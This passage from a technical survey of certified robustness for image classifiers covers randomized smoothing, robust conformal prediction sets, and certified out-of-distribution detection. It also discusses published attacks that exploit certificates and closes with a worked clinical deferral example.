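| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.3 (97.4%) | 2.8 (96.2%) |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.2 (98.7%) | 3.5 (98.0%) |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.7 (99.6%) | 4.3 (98.7%) |

Coverage on unaltered images is above 90% because the sets are made larger to allow for an attack. The gap between the methods widens when the coverage target is higher. For 95% coverage with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, CDF-aware sets average 6.7 labels and BinCP sets average 3.3. BinCP also gives smaller sets when the network was trained on a different noise level from the one used for smoothing. For a network trained with σ = 0.12 and smoothed with σ = 0.25, CDF-aware sets contain all ten labels at every radius, while BinCP sets average 4.9 labels at a radius of 0.06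 and 6.3 at 0.25.

On ImageNet, CDF-aware sets with 2,000 copies contained all 1,000 labels at 90% coverage, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski made their main comparison at 85%. They suspect the large number of classes is the cause, since the failure probability α must be split among them.

A calculation supports this and shows why BinCP is affected less. Suppose α is 0.01 and half of it is divided among the 1,000 labels. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which CDF-aware sets use for test scores, then adds at least 0.015 to every label's score, even if the label scores 0 on all 2,000 copies. If the threshold is below 0.015, every label enters the set. With this many classes, the threshold is likely to be low because the true label of a hard image may have a very small score.

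BinCP compares the share of scores that reach s instead of the scores themselves. With the same α and 200 calibration images, a label whose sampled scores never reach s could still have a true share of up to 0.6%. At r = 0.5, inclusion in the set requires a share of about 40%, so this label is excluded.

### Does the distribution-based bound still matter?

Without an allowance for sampling error, BinCP and CDF-aware sets were similar in size on ImageNet. The gap between them on ImageNet therefore comes from sampling, and knowing the distribution at every level seems to have no clear advantage over knowing it at one well-chosen level.

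One reason is that BinCP converts every score to 0 or 1 before applying the mean-based bound. For binary scores, the mean-based and distribution-based bounds are equal, so using the distribution doesn't tighten the bound. The conversion loses little because a prediction set only needs to include or exclude each label. Conformal calibration can give the same coverage with almost any measure of agreement between input and label, so the average score isn't needed.

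BinCP makes the distribution-based bound largely unnecessary for prediction sets but does not replace it as a confidence certificate. For the earlier photograph, with scores of 0.9 for "cat" on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the rest, the distribution-based bound at r = 1 was 0.62. The level 0.9 alone guarantees an average of only 0.9 × 0.437 = 0.39, and the level 0.4 alone guarantees 0.40.

### A guarantee from one noisy copy

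BinCP needs about 150 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 to produce small sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) reduce this to one with RCP1, which applies the smoothing bound to the coverage probability rather than to individual images' scores.

One adds a single random draw of noise to each calibration image and each new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction. The noise treats all images alike, so they stay exchangeable. For a given image, let c be the probability, over its own noise, that the set contains the true label. An attack can reduce c to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r). This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average over all images is at least its value at the average c. If the average coverage without an attack is 1 − β′, the coverage under attack is therefore at least

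Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − β′) − r)

To guarantee 90% coverage under attack, one calibrates for a coverage of Φ(1.28 + r) on unaltered images. The method doesn't estimate any average from samples, so it needs no allowance for sampling error.

But the higher target requires more calibration images. If β′(n + 1) is less than 1, no threshold exists and the set must contain every label. The table compares this requirement with the CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.25. The first three columns follow from the formula, and the last two are measured on unaltered images.

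| Radius | Coverage to calibrate for | Calibration images needed | Measured coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 93.6% | 15 | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| 0.12 | 96.1% | 25 | 96.1% | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 88 | 99.0% | 4.2 |
| 0.37 | 99.7% | 347 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.50 | 99.95% | about 1,940 | 100% | 10 |

The experiments used about 205 images for calibration, a tenth of the 2,048. This explains why the average set jumps from 4.2 labels to all ten between radii of 0.25 and 0.37. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that the size of the calibration set ultimately doesn't affect performance, but here it determines the largest radius at which the sets are useful.

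At moderate radii, RCP1 sets are about as large as BinCP sets based on 64 to 128 copies. This saves enough computation to make larger networks practical. For a vision transformer that first removes the noise with a diffusion model, processing 5,000 ImageNet images took less than 3 minutes with one copy each and almost 6 hours with 128. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.12, the sets averaged 18 labels and included the correct label for 93.6% of unaltered images. Set sizes varied widely, with 12% of sets containing at most one label and 56% at most ten.

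RCP1's guarantee is also weaker than that of the earlier methods, which ensure that a label in the original image's ordinary set stays in the altered image's robust set, apart from sampling failures. RCP1 ensures this only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage, so the system has to draw new noise for each input. The sets for the same image can also differ considerably between runs, more than BinCP's do.

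The argument also works for errors other than a missing label. Conformal risk control generalizes conformal prediction to limit the average of any bounded loss. Zargarbashi and colleagues used it to mark the regions of street scenes that might contain pedestrians, limiting the average share of pedestrian pixels missed to 15%. Pedestrians filled only 1.6% of the picture, and the marked region covered 19%. Guaranteeing the same limit under perturbations within a radius of 0.06 enlarged the marked region to 25%.

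Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the quick label test described earlier, which approves or rejects a single label and so has no set size. The loss is the rate of false approvals. With one noisy copy per calibration input, the general recipe limits the average loss before an attack to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r), so an attack can raise it to at most 5%. For σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, this limit is 2.7%.

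### Bounds without noise

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use networks built to have a limited slope instead of adding noise. If the conformity score changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attack of length R can lower it by at most L · R. Because the limit L holds everywhere, one run of the network gives a proven bound with no sampling error.

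Massena and colleagues report smaller sets and less computation than earlier robust methods in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) reply that such work uses radii about ten times smaller, for example 0.02 instead of 0.25, and report that RCP1 gives smaller sets at these radii too. But their CIFAR-10 comparison used a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, so the advantage may come from the better network rather than the method. Comparing both methods on networks of equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

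Massena and colleagues also ask how much coverage ordinary sets keep under attack, which matters to users who want small sets but need to know the risk. They found a mistake in two earlier answers, one by Gendler and colleagues and the other in the 2024 paper on CDF-aware sets. They describe the mistake as a form of overfitting, and it doesn't affect the robust sets in either paper. To avoid it, they use a second set of labeled examples and count how often the true label stays in the ordinary set even with its worst possible score. This gives a lower bound on coverage that holds for all radii at once, with a chosen probability.

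### Coverage is an average over inputs

Coverage is an average over inputs, so 90% coverage doesn't mean that each particular set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs are easy and 100 are hard. If the sets for the easy ones always contain the true label and the sets for the hard ones never do, coverage is still 90%. Robust coverage is also an average, so it allows this outcome even without an attack.

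The softmax score tends to produce a milder form of this pattern, covering easy images too often and hard ones too rarely. A common alternative scores each label by adding up the softmax scores of all labels ranked above it, which makes coverage more even but usually gives slightly larger sets. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, using this score increased the average BinCP set size on CIFAR-10 from 2.4 labels to 2.5.

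The theorem doesn't guarantee the target coverage for small sets. In the ImageNet tests of RCP1 with a vision transformer, however, sets of at most five labels contained the true label more often than the target required. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski looked for poorly covered groups by dividing CIFAR-10 images into many random slices. Smoothing improved coverage in the worst slice compared with an unsmoothed network, and BinCP kept the improvement. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement either, and a group that the slices don't isolate could still be badly covered.

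The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so a system with a fixed threshold may have coverage above or below the target. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a system could easily have 86% coverage for as long as it keeps its threshold. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

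## When a confidence certificate informs and when it misleads

Suppose a system labels a photograph "cat" with a smoothed score of 0.95. With σ = 0.25, the mean-based bound guarantees a smoothed score of at least 0.74 after any change of length 0.25 or less. The guarantee covers only the average "cat" score over noisy copies, at inputs within 0.25 of the photograph that the system received. A user can't infer from it that the animal is probably a cat, that nobody has tampered with the photograph, or that the network's ordinary score will stay at or above 0.74.

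### Strong certificates for wrong labels

The bound doesn't depend on the true label. If the photograph actually shows a dog, the prediction is wrong but the certificate is still 0.74, and it proves that no change of length 0.25 or less can make the smoothed classifier give the right answer.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that predicts the same class for every input with an expected value of 0.75. With ten equally common classes, it is right one time in ten, yet every input gets a certificate. If 0.75 is a constant softmax score, using 100,000 noisy copies of an input is enough to certify that its smoothed score stays above one half for perturbations up to a radius of 0.52.

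Certified accuracy doesn't show how often a system certifies a wrong label, because it counts only certificates for correct labels. If certified accuracy is 54% on 1,000 images, the system may have issued 540 certificates, all for correct labels, or 900 certificates, 360 of them for wrong labels. A user who sees a certificate needs to know what share of certificates are for correct labels, which is 100% in the first case and 60% in the second.

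### High scores on unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common type built from units that output max(0, t), approaches 1 far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

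The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the differences between logits change linearly with α. Unless two classes have identical linear functions in that region, for almost every x one logit's lead over all the others grows without limit, and the softmax score for that class approaches 1. With ten classes, a lead of 10 over every other logit gives a score above 0.999. Temperature scaling only delays this, because it divides the growing lead by a fixed number.

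The score averaged over noise also approaches 1 as α grows, and so does its certified lower bound at any fixed radius. The logits of a ReLU network have a limited slope, so noise of a given length can change the lead only by a limited amount, while the lead keeps growing with α.

The theorem requires unbounded inputs, but the color values of an image lie between 0 and 1, so the evidence for real images comes from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network in the usual way and another to give low scores on noise images, including some altered to raise the score. The table shows the average top score in a single run without smoothing.

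| Test images | Ordinary training | Training for low scores on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.000 | 0.112 |

The second network learned to give noise the lowest possible top score, 0.1 for ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, its average score didn't change. Networks trained for smoothing may give such images different scores, but the bounds don't require those scores to be low.

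If an unfamiliar photograph has a smoothed score of 0.95, the lower bound proves that this unjustified confidence persists under small perturbations. An attacker can also raise a score that is low, as it should be. Suppose the smoothed "cat" score of a chimpanzee photograph is 0.30. At r = 1, the mean-based bounds allow any value from 0.06 to 0.68. Only the upper bound limits how far an attacker can raise the score to make the system accept the image as a cat.

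The attacker may choose any class, so an upper bound for "cat" alone isn't enough. One can instead average the highest score on each noisy copy, whichever class it belongs to. This average is at least as large as the smoothed score of every class, so an upper bound on it also bounds each class's smoothed score. If the highest scores on copies of the chimpanzee photograph are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.35, the distribution-based upper bound at r = 1 is 0.33.

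### Certified upper bounds without smoothing

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) certifies upper bounds on the ordinary score, computed without noise. Its method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each color value and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

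At the last layer, the method gives an upper limit u_{kl} on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. The softmax formula turns these limits into a bound on the score:

score of class k ≤ 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_{kl})

The sum includes l = k, for which u_{kk} = 0. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, no score can exceed about 0.23.

For an ordinary network, the ranges grow so wide that the bound is useless. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the logit limits small around images from a large, varied collection, while still teaching it the real classes as usual. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network gives a chimpanzee photograph a score below 0.227 for every class, even if each color value changes by up to 0.01.

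The guaranteed AUROC measures how well the confidence score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones when each altered unfamiliar image is assigned its highest possible score. For a classifier of house numbers, it was at least 97% against three collections of other photographs. The classifier's accuracy on house numbers was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% of an ordinary network.

The guarantee was much weaker for CIFAR-10. Against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 86% without an attack, but the guaranteed value was only 42%, below the 50% of random guessing. That was still higher than the leading uncertified method's AUROC, which fell to 11% under an actual attack. Another network in the same paper, trained on handwritten digits, gave letters an average score of only 27%, but its guaranteed AUROC against letters was 3% when each pixel could change by 0.3. A network can therefore give unfamiliar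 images low scores even when no one can prove that those scores stay low under perturbation.

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 90.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% for an interval method that certifies labels on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2/255. Keeping scores low around images outside the known classes reduces accuracy less than keeping labels fixed around images from those classes.

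*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports similar guarantees that also prevent high scores far from the training data, with almost no loss of accuracy. For the larger change of 8/255 per color value, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified methods still could not compete with networks trained on attacked images.

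### The received image and the original

A system computes its certificate for the image it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. The guarantee for the original image depends on the distance between the two, which the certificate can't determine. The photograph scored 0.95 for "cat" as received, so the original scored at least 0.74 if the two images are no more than 0.25 apart. The guaranteed score drops to 0.36 at a distance of 0.5 and to 0.01 at a distance of 1.

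A lower bound computed for the received image limits how much an attacker within distance r can have inflated the score. If the attacker raises the chimpanzee's "cat" score from 0.30 to 0.68, the lower bound at the altered image is 0.30 for r = 1, so a system that requires a lower bound of at least 0.5 would reject the image. But the same test accepts an unaltered chimpanzee photograph if its "cat" score is high enough.

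A change can look slight and still be longer than the certified radius. Adding 0.05 to every color value of a CIFAR-10 photograph makes it only a little brighter, but the change has a length of 2.8. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploits this to create images that receive a wrong label with a strong label certificate. Its Shadow Attack favors changes that vary smoothly across the image, shift the overall color little and affect red, green and blue alike, so the result still looks natural even though the attack doesn't directly limit the length of the change.

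The attack adjusts the image until 400 noisy copies consistently get the same wrong label. It succeeded on every validation image for which the smoothed classifier gave a label rather than abstaining. The table shows the average label radius for unaltered and attacked images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
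| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average, but in the last two rows their average radii are smaller. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, so a wider search might have found stronger certificates. Even the smaller radii are large enough to look reassuring.

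The certificates are valid, as Ghiasi and colleagues emphasize. Every image within the certified radius gets the same wrong label, and the original image lies outside that radius.

The attack was not tested on confidence certificates, but it should work on them too. It minimizes the average of −log(score of the wrong class) over noisy copies of the input. By Jensen's inequality, if this average is L, the smoothed score of the wrong class is at least exp(−L), so an average of 0.1 means a smoothed score of at least 0.90.

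Certificates can also help an attacker. If a system publishes the radius within which a label can't change, the attacker needn't search inside it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. An attacker could similarly use a published confidence certificate to learn how far the image must move before its score can drop below a threshold.

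### The smoothed score and the deployed network

A guarantee for the smoothed score doesn't apply to the ordinary network, which developers may be tempted to deploy instead because a single run takes much less computation. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies lie about 14 away from the original photograph. The ordinary network could give "cat" a score of 0 at every input within a distance of 1 of the photograph, and the smoothed score would hardly change because almost no noisy copies land there.

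The smoothed score can differ from the network's original score even without an attack. Suppose a network gives its predicted class a score of 0.90 on clean photographs and is right 90% of the time. On noisy copies, it gives that class 0.95 in 70% of cases and 0.05 in the rest, so the smoothed score is 0.68. If the smoothed classifier is still right on 90% of the photographs, it is underconfident, even though the original network was calibrated. Noise can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues.

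Developers have to measure calibration on the smoothed scores that users will see. If they correct these scores with a fixed increasing function, they can apply the same function to the lower and upper bounds. For example, if the function changes a score of 0.95 to 0.98 and its lower bound of 0.74 to 0.85, the corrected score is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.85. The score may still be inaccurate under attack, because the guarantee only limits its value.

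A system also departs from the certified procedure if it discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the usual radius. If a system discards 90% of the copies and labels 90% of the rest "cat", it reports a vote share of 0.90, even though only 9% of all copies were kept and labeled "cat". The share of copies kept can change when the input changes, and the usual proof doesn't account for that.

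Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 system that discards noisy copies of an image with a top score of 0.9 or less, using σ = 0.25. At a radius of 0.5, the usual formula applied to the remaining votes appeared to certify 60% of the images correctly. A valid calculation, which keeps the discarded copies in the total, certified 32%, while ordinary smoothing without discarding certified 39%. In a separate set of 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the supposedly certified radius.

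Average scores have the same problem. Suppose half the copies are discarded and the other half have an average "cat" score of 0.96. The mean-based formula gives 0.77 at r = 1, which isn't a valid bound. Counting each discarded copy as a score of 0 lowers the average to 0.48 and gives a valid bound of 0.15. The 0.15 bound also holds for the average over the remaining copies, because dividing by the share kept can't lower the average.

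### What a radius means for each pixel

A Euclidean radius R covers every simultaneous change of up to R/√d in each of d coordinates. If an attacker may change all the color values, the covered change per value is much smaller than the radius suggests. The table gives the change per value that R = 0.25 covers and the radius needed to cover two per-value limits common in attack studies.

| Dataset | Color values | Covered by R = 0.25 | Radius for 2/255 | Radius for 8/255 |
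|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.15/255 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.16/255 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

A radius of 0.25 covers a change of one step (1/255) in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but in only 4,064 values, or 2.7%, of an ImageNet image.

Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting a certified radius from one ℓp length to another. The ℓp length of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. If q is greater than p, a certificate with an ℓp radius R guarantees an ℓq radius of only d^(1/q − 1/p) · R, where d is the number of input dimensions. For p = 2 and q = ∞, this is R/√d. If q is smaller than p, the guaranteed radius is still R.

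A different kind of noise can't fix this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for p > 2 and a wide class of noise distributions that are independent across coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with the input dimension d in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best generalized Gaussian noise. Uniform noise within an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball does worse.

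A larger σ can increase the label radius, but even unanimous votes from 100,000 copies give a radius of only 3.81σ. Covering 8/255 on ImageNet would therefore require σ to be at least 3.2. Because color values range only from 0 to 1, that much noise would hide the picture. For CIFAR-10, the minimum σ is 0.46, and classifiers can still work at that noise level.

With Gaussian noise, the Euclidean radius need not shrink as the dimension d grows, although published descriptions seem to conflict. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the radius doesn't depend on dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that it diminishes as d grows, citing an upper limit with a factor of 5/√d. But the limit's other factor is a quantile of the length of the noise, which is about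 σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the limit is about 5σ in high dimensions. For σ = 0.25, it is about 1.25 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The radius can still shrink as the dimension d grows if the noise level σ has to shrink too. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows this for classes that occupy a bounded region. Suppose a class fills a ball of radius 1. At the center, the class keeps its majority only if most noisy copies stay inside the ball, so σ must be below roughly 1/√d. That limit is about 0.18 in 30 dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072. How much noise real images tolerate therefore matters more than the formula for the radius.

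### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security and may even harm it, a result they call security theater. Certificates exist for both clean and attacked inputs, they write, so a certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place. Users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other defenses. An attacker can switch to a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover, such as a rotation, or use the certificate to guide the attack.

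They also criticize how researchers report certificates. Papers rarely compare how much computation different methods need in a way that helps someone choose between them. Papers also mostly test on the same few image datasets and seldom explain what a radius of, say, 2 means for a particular dataset. The proposed remedies include sharing carefully checked code, making tests closer to real use, and letting only trusted users see certificates.

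The paper considers two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept this but expect false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They don't measure how users react to certificates, so this is a prediction that could be tested. The second reply is that certificates are still research tools for technical users, who understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues respond that the results also reach people who don't understand those limits, and that researchers are responsible for how they present their results. Kumar and colleagues had already warned, in their paper on certified confidence, that certificates can convey a false sense of confidence.

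A missing certificate is weak evidence that someone attacked an image, because many clean images also lack one. On ImageNet, for example, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues labeled many unaltered images correctly but could not certify those labels at a radius of 0.5. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate.

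A certificate is informative if something other than the certificate limits how much an attacker can change the input. If no change can be larger than R, a label certificate proves that the original had the same label, and Cullen and colleagues accept this. The disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers face this limit. On a website where anyone can upload a file, nothing keeps changes below 0.25. The assumption is easier to defend if images come directly from a trusted camera and the only distortion is small and measured.

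### A worked example of deferral

Suppose a clinic's classifier labels eye photographs "healthy" or "diseased". The system accepts a label if its smoothed score is at least 0.80 and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. Possible changes have a length of at most 0.125, and σ is 0.25, so r = 0.5. The clinic checked the classifier on 1,000 unaltered photographs with these hypothetical results:

| Smoothed score of the original | Photographs | Wrong labels |
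|---|---|---|
| 0.967 or more | 350 | 7 |
| 0.910 to 0.967 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.800 to 0.910 | 150 | 18 |
| 0.634 to 0.800 | 150 | 45 |
| Below 0.634 | 250 | 120 |

Without an attack, the system accepts 600 labels, 32 of them wrong. An attacker can raise a score of 0.634 to at most 0.80, so up to 45 more wrong labels could pass.

The clinic can instead require the lower bound for the received photograph to be at least 0.80, which under the mean-based bound requires a received score of at least 0.910. The original of any accepted photograph then scored at least 0.80 for the same label, so at most 32 wrong labels can pass. An original that scores 0.967 or more is always accepted, because no attack within the radius can push its score below 0.910.

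| Rule for acceptance | Accepted without an attack | Wrong without an attack | Most wrong labels under attack | Lowest accuracy of accepted labels under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at least 0.80 | 600 | 32 | 77 | 85.0% |
| Lower bound at least 0.80 | 450 | 14 | 32 | 91.5% |

In the last column, the attacker gets as many wrong labels as possible to pass and forces as many correct ones as possible to a doctor. The stricter rule limits this damage, but it sends 150 more cases to a doctor even without an attack.

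The distribution-based bound can avoid some of these referrals. If the scores on noisy copies of a received photograph are spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.96, their mean is 0.88. The mean-based bound is then 0.75, so the system would refer the case. The distribution-based bound is 0.86, so the system can accept the label, and the limit of 32 wrong labels still holds.

The certificate helps the clinic only if several conditions hold. The system must use the smoothed score and label for its decisions, with an allowance for sampling error. The changes must be no longer than 0.125, which the clinic has to establish from how the photographs reach the system. New photographs must resemble the 1,000 in the check. If a new camera produces wrong labels with scores of 0.97, both rules will accept them, so the clinic needs a separate test for unfamiliar images. Doctors must also have time for the extra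 150 cases per 1,000, since the protection comes from their review of the cases the system can't certify.
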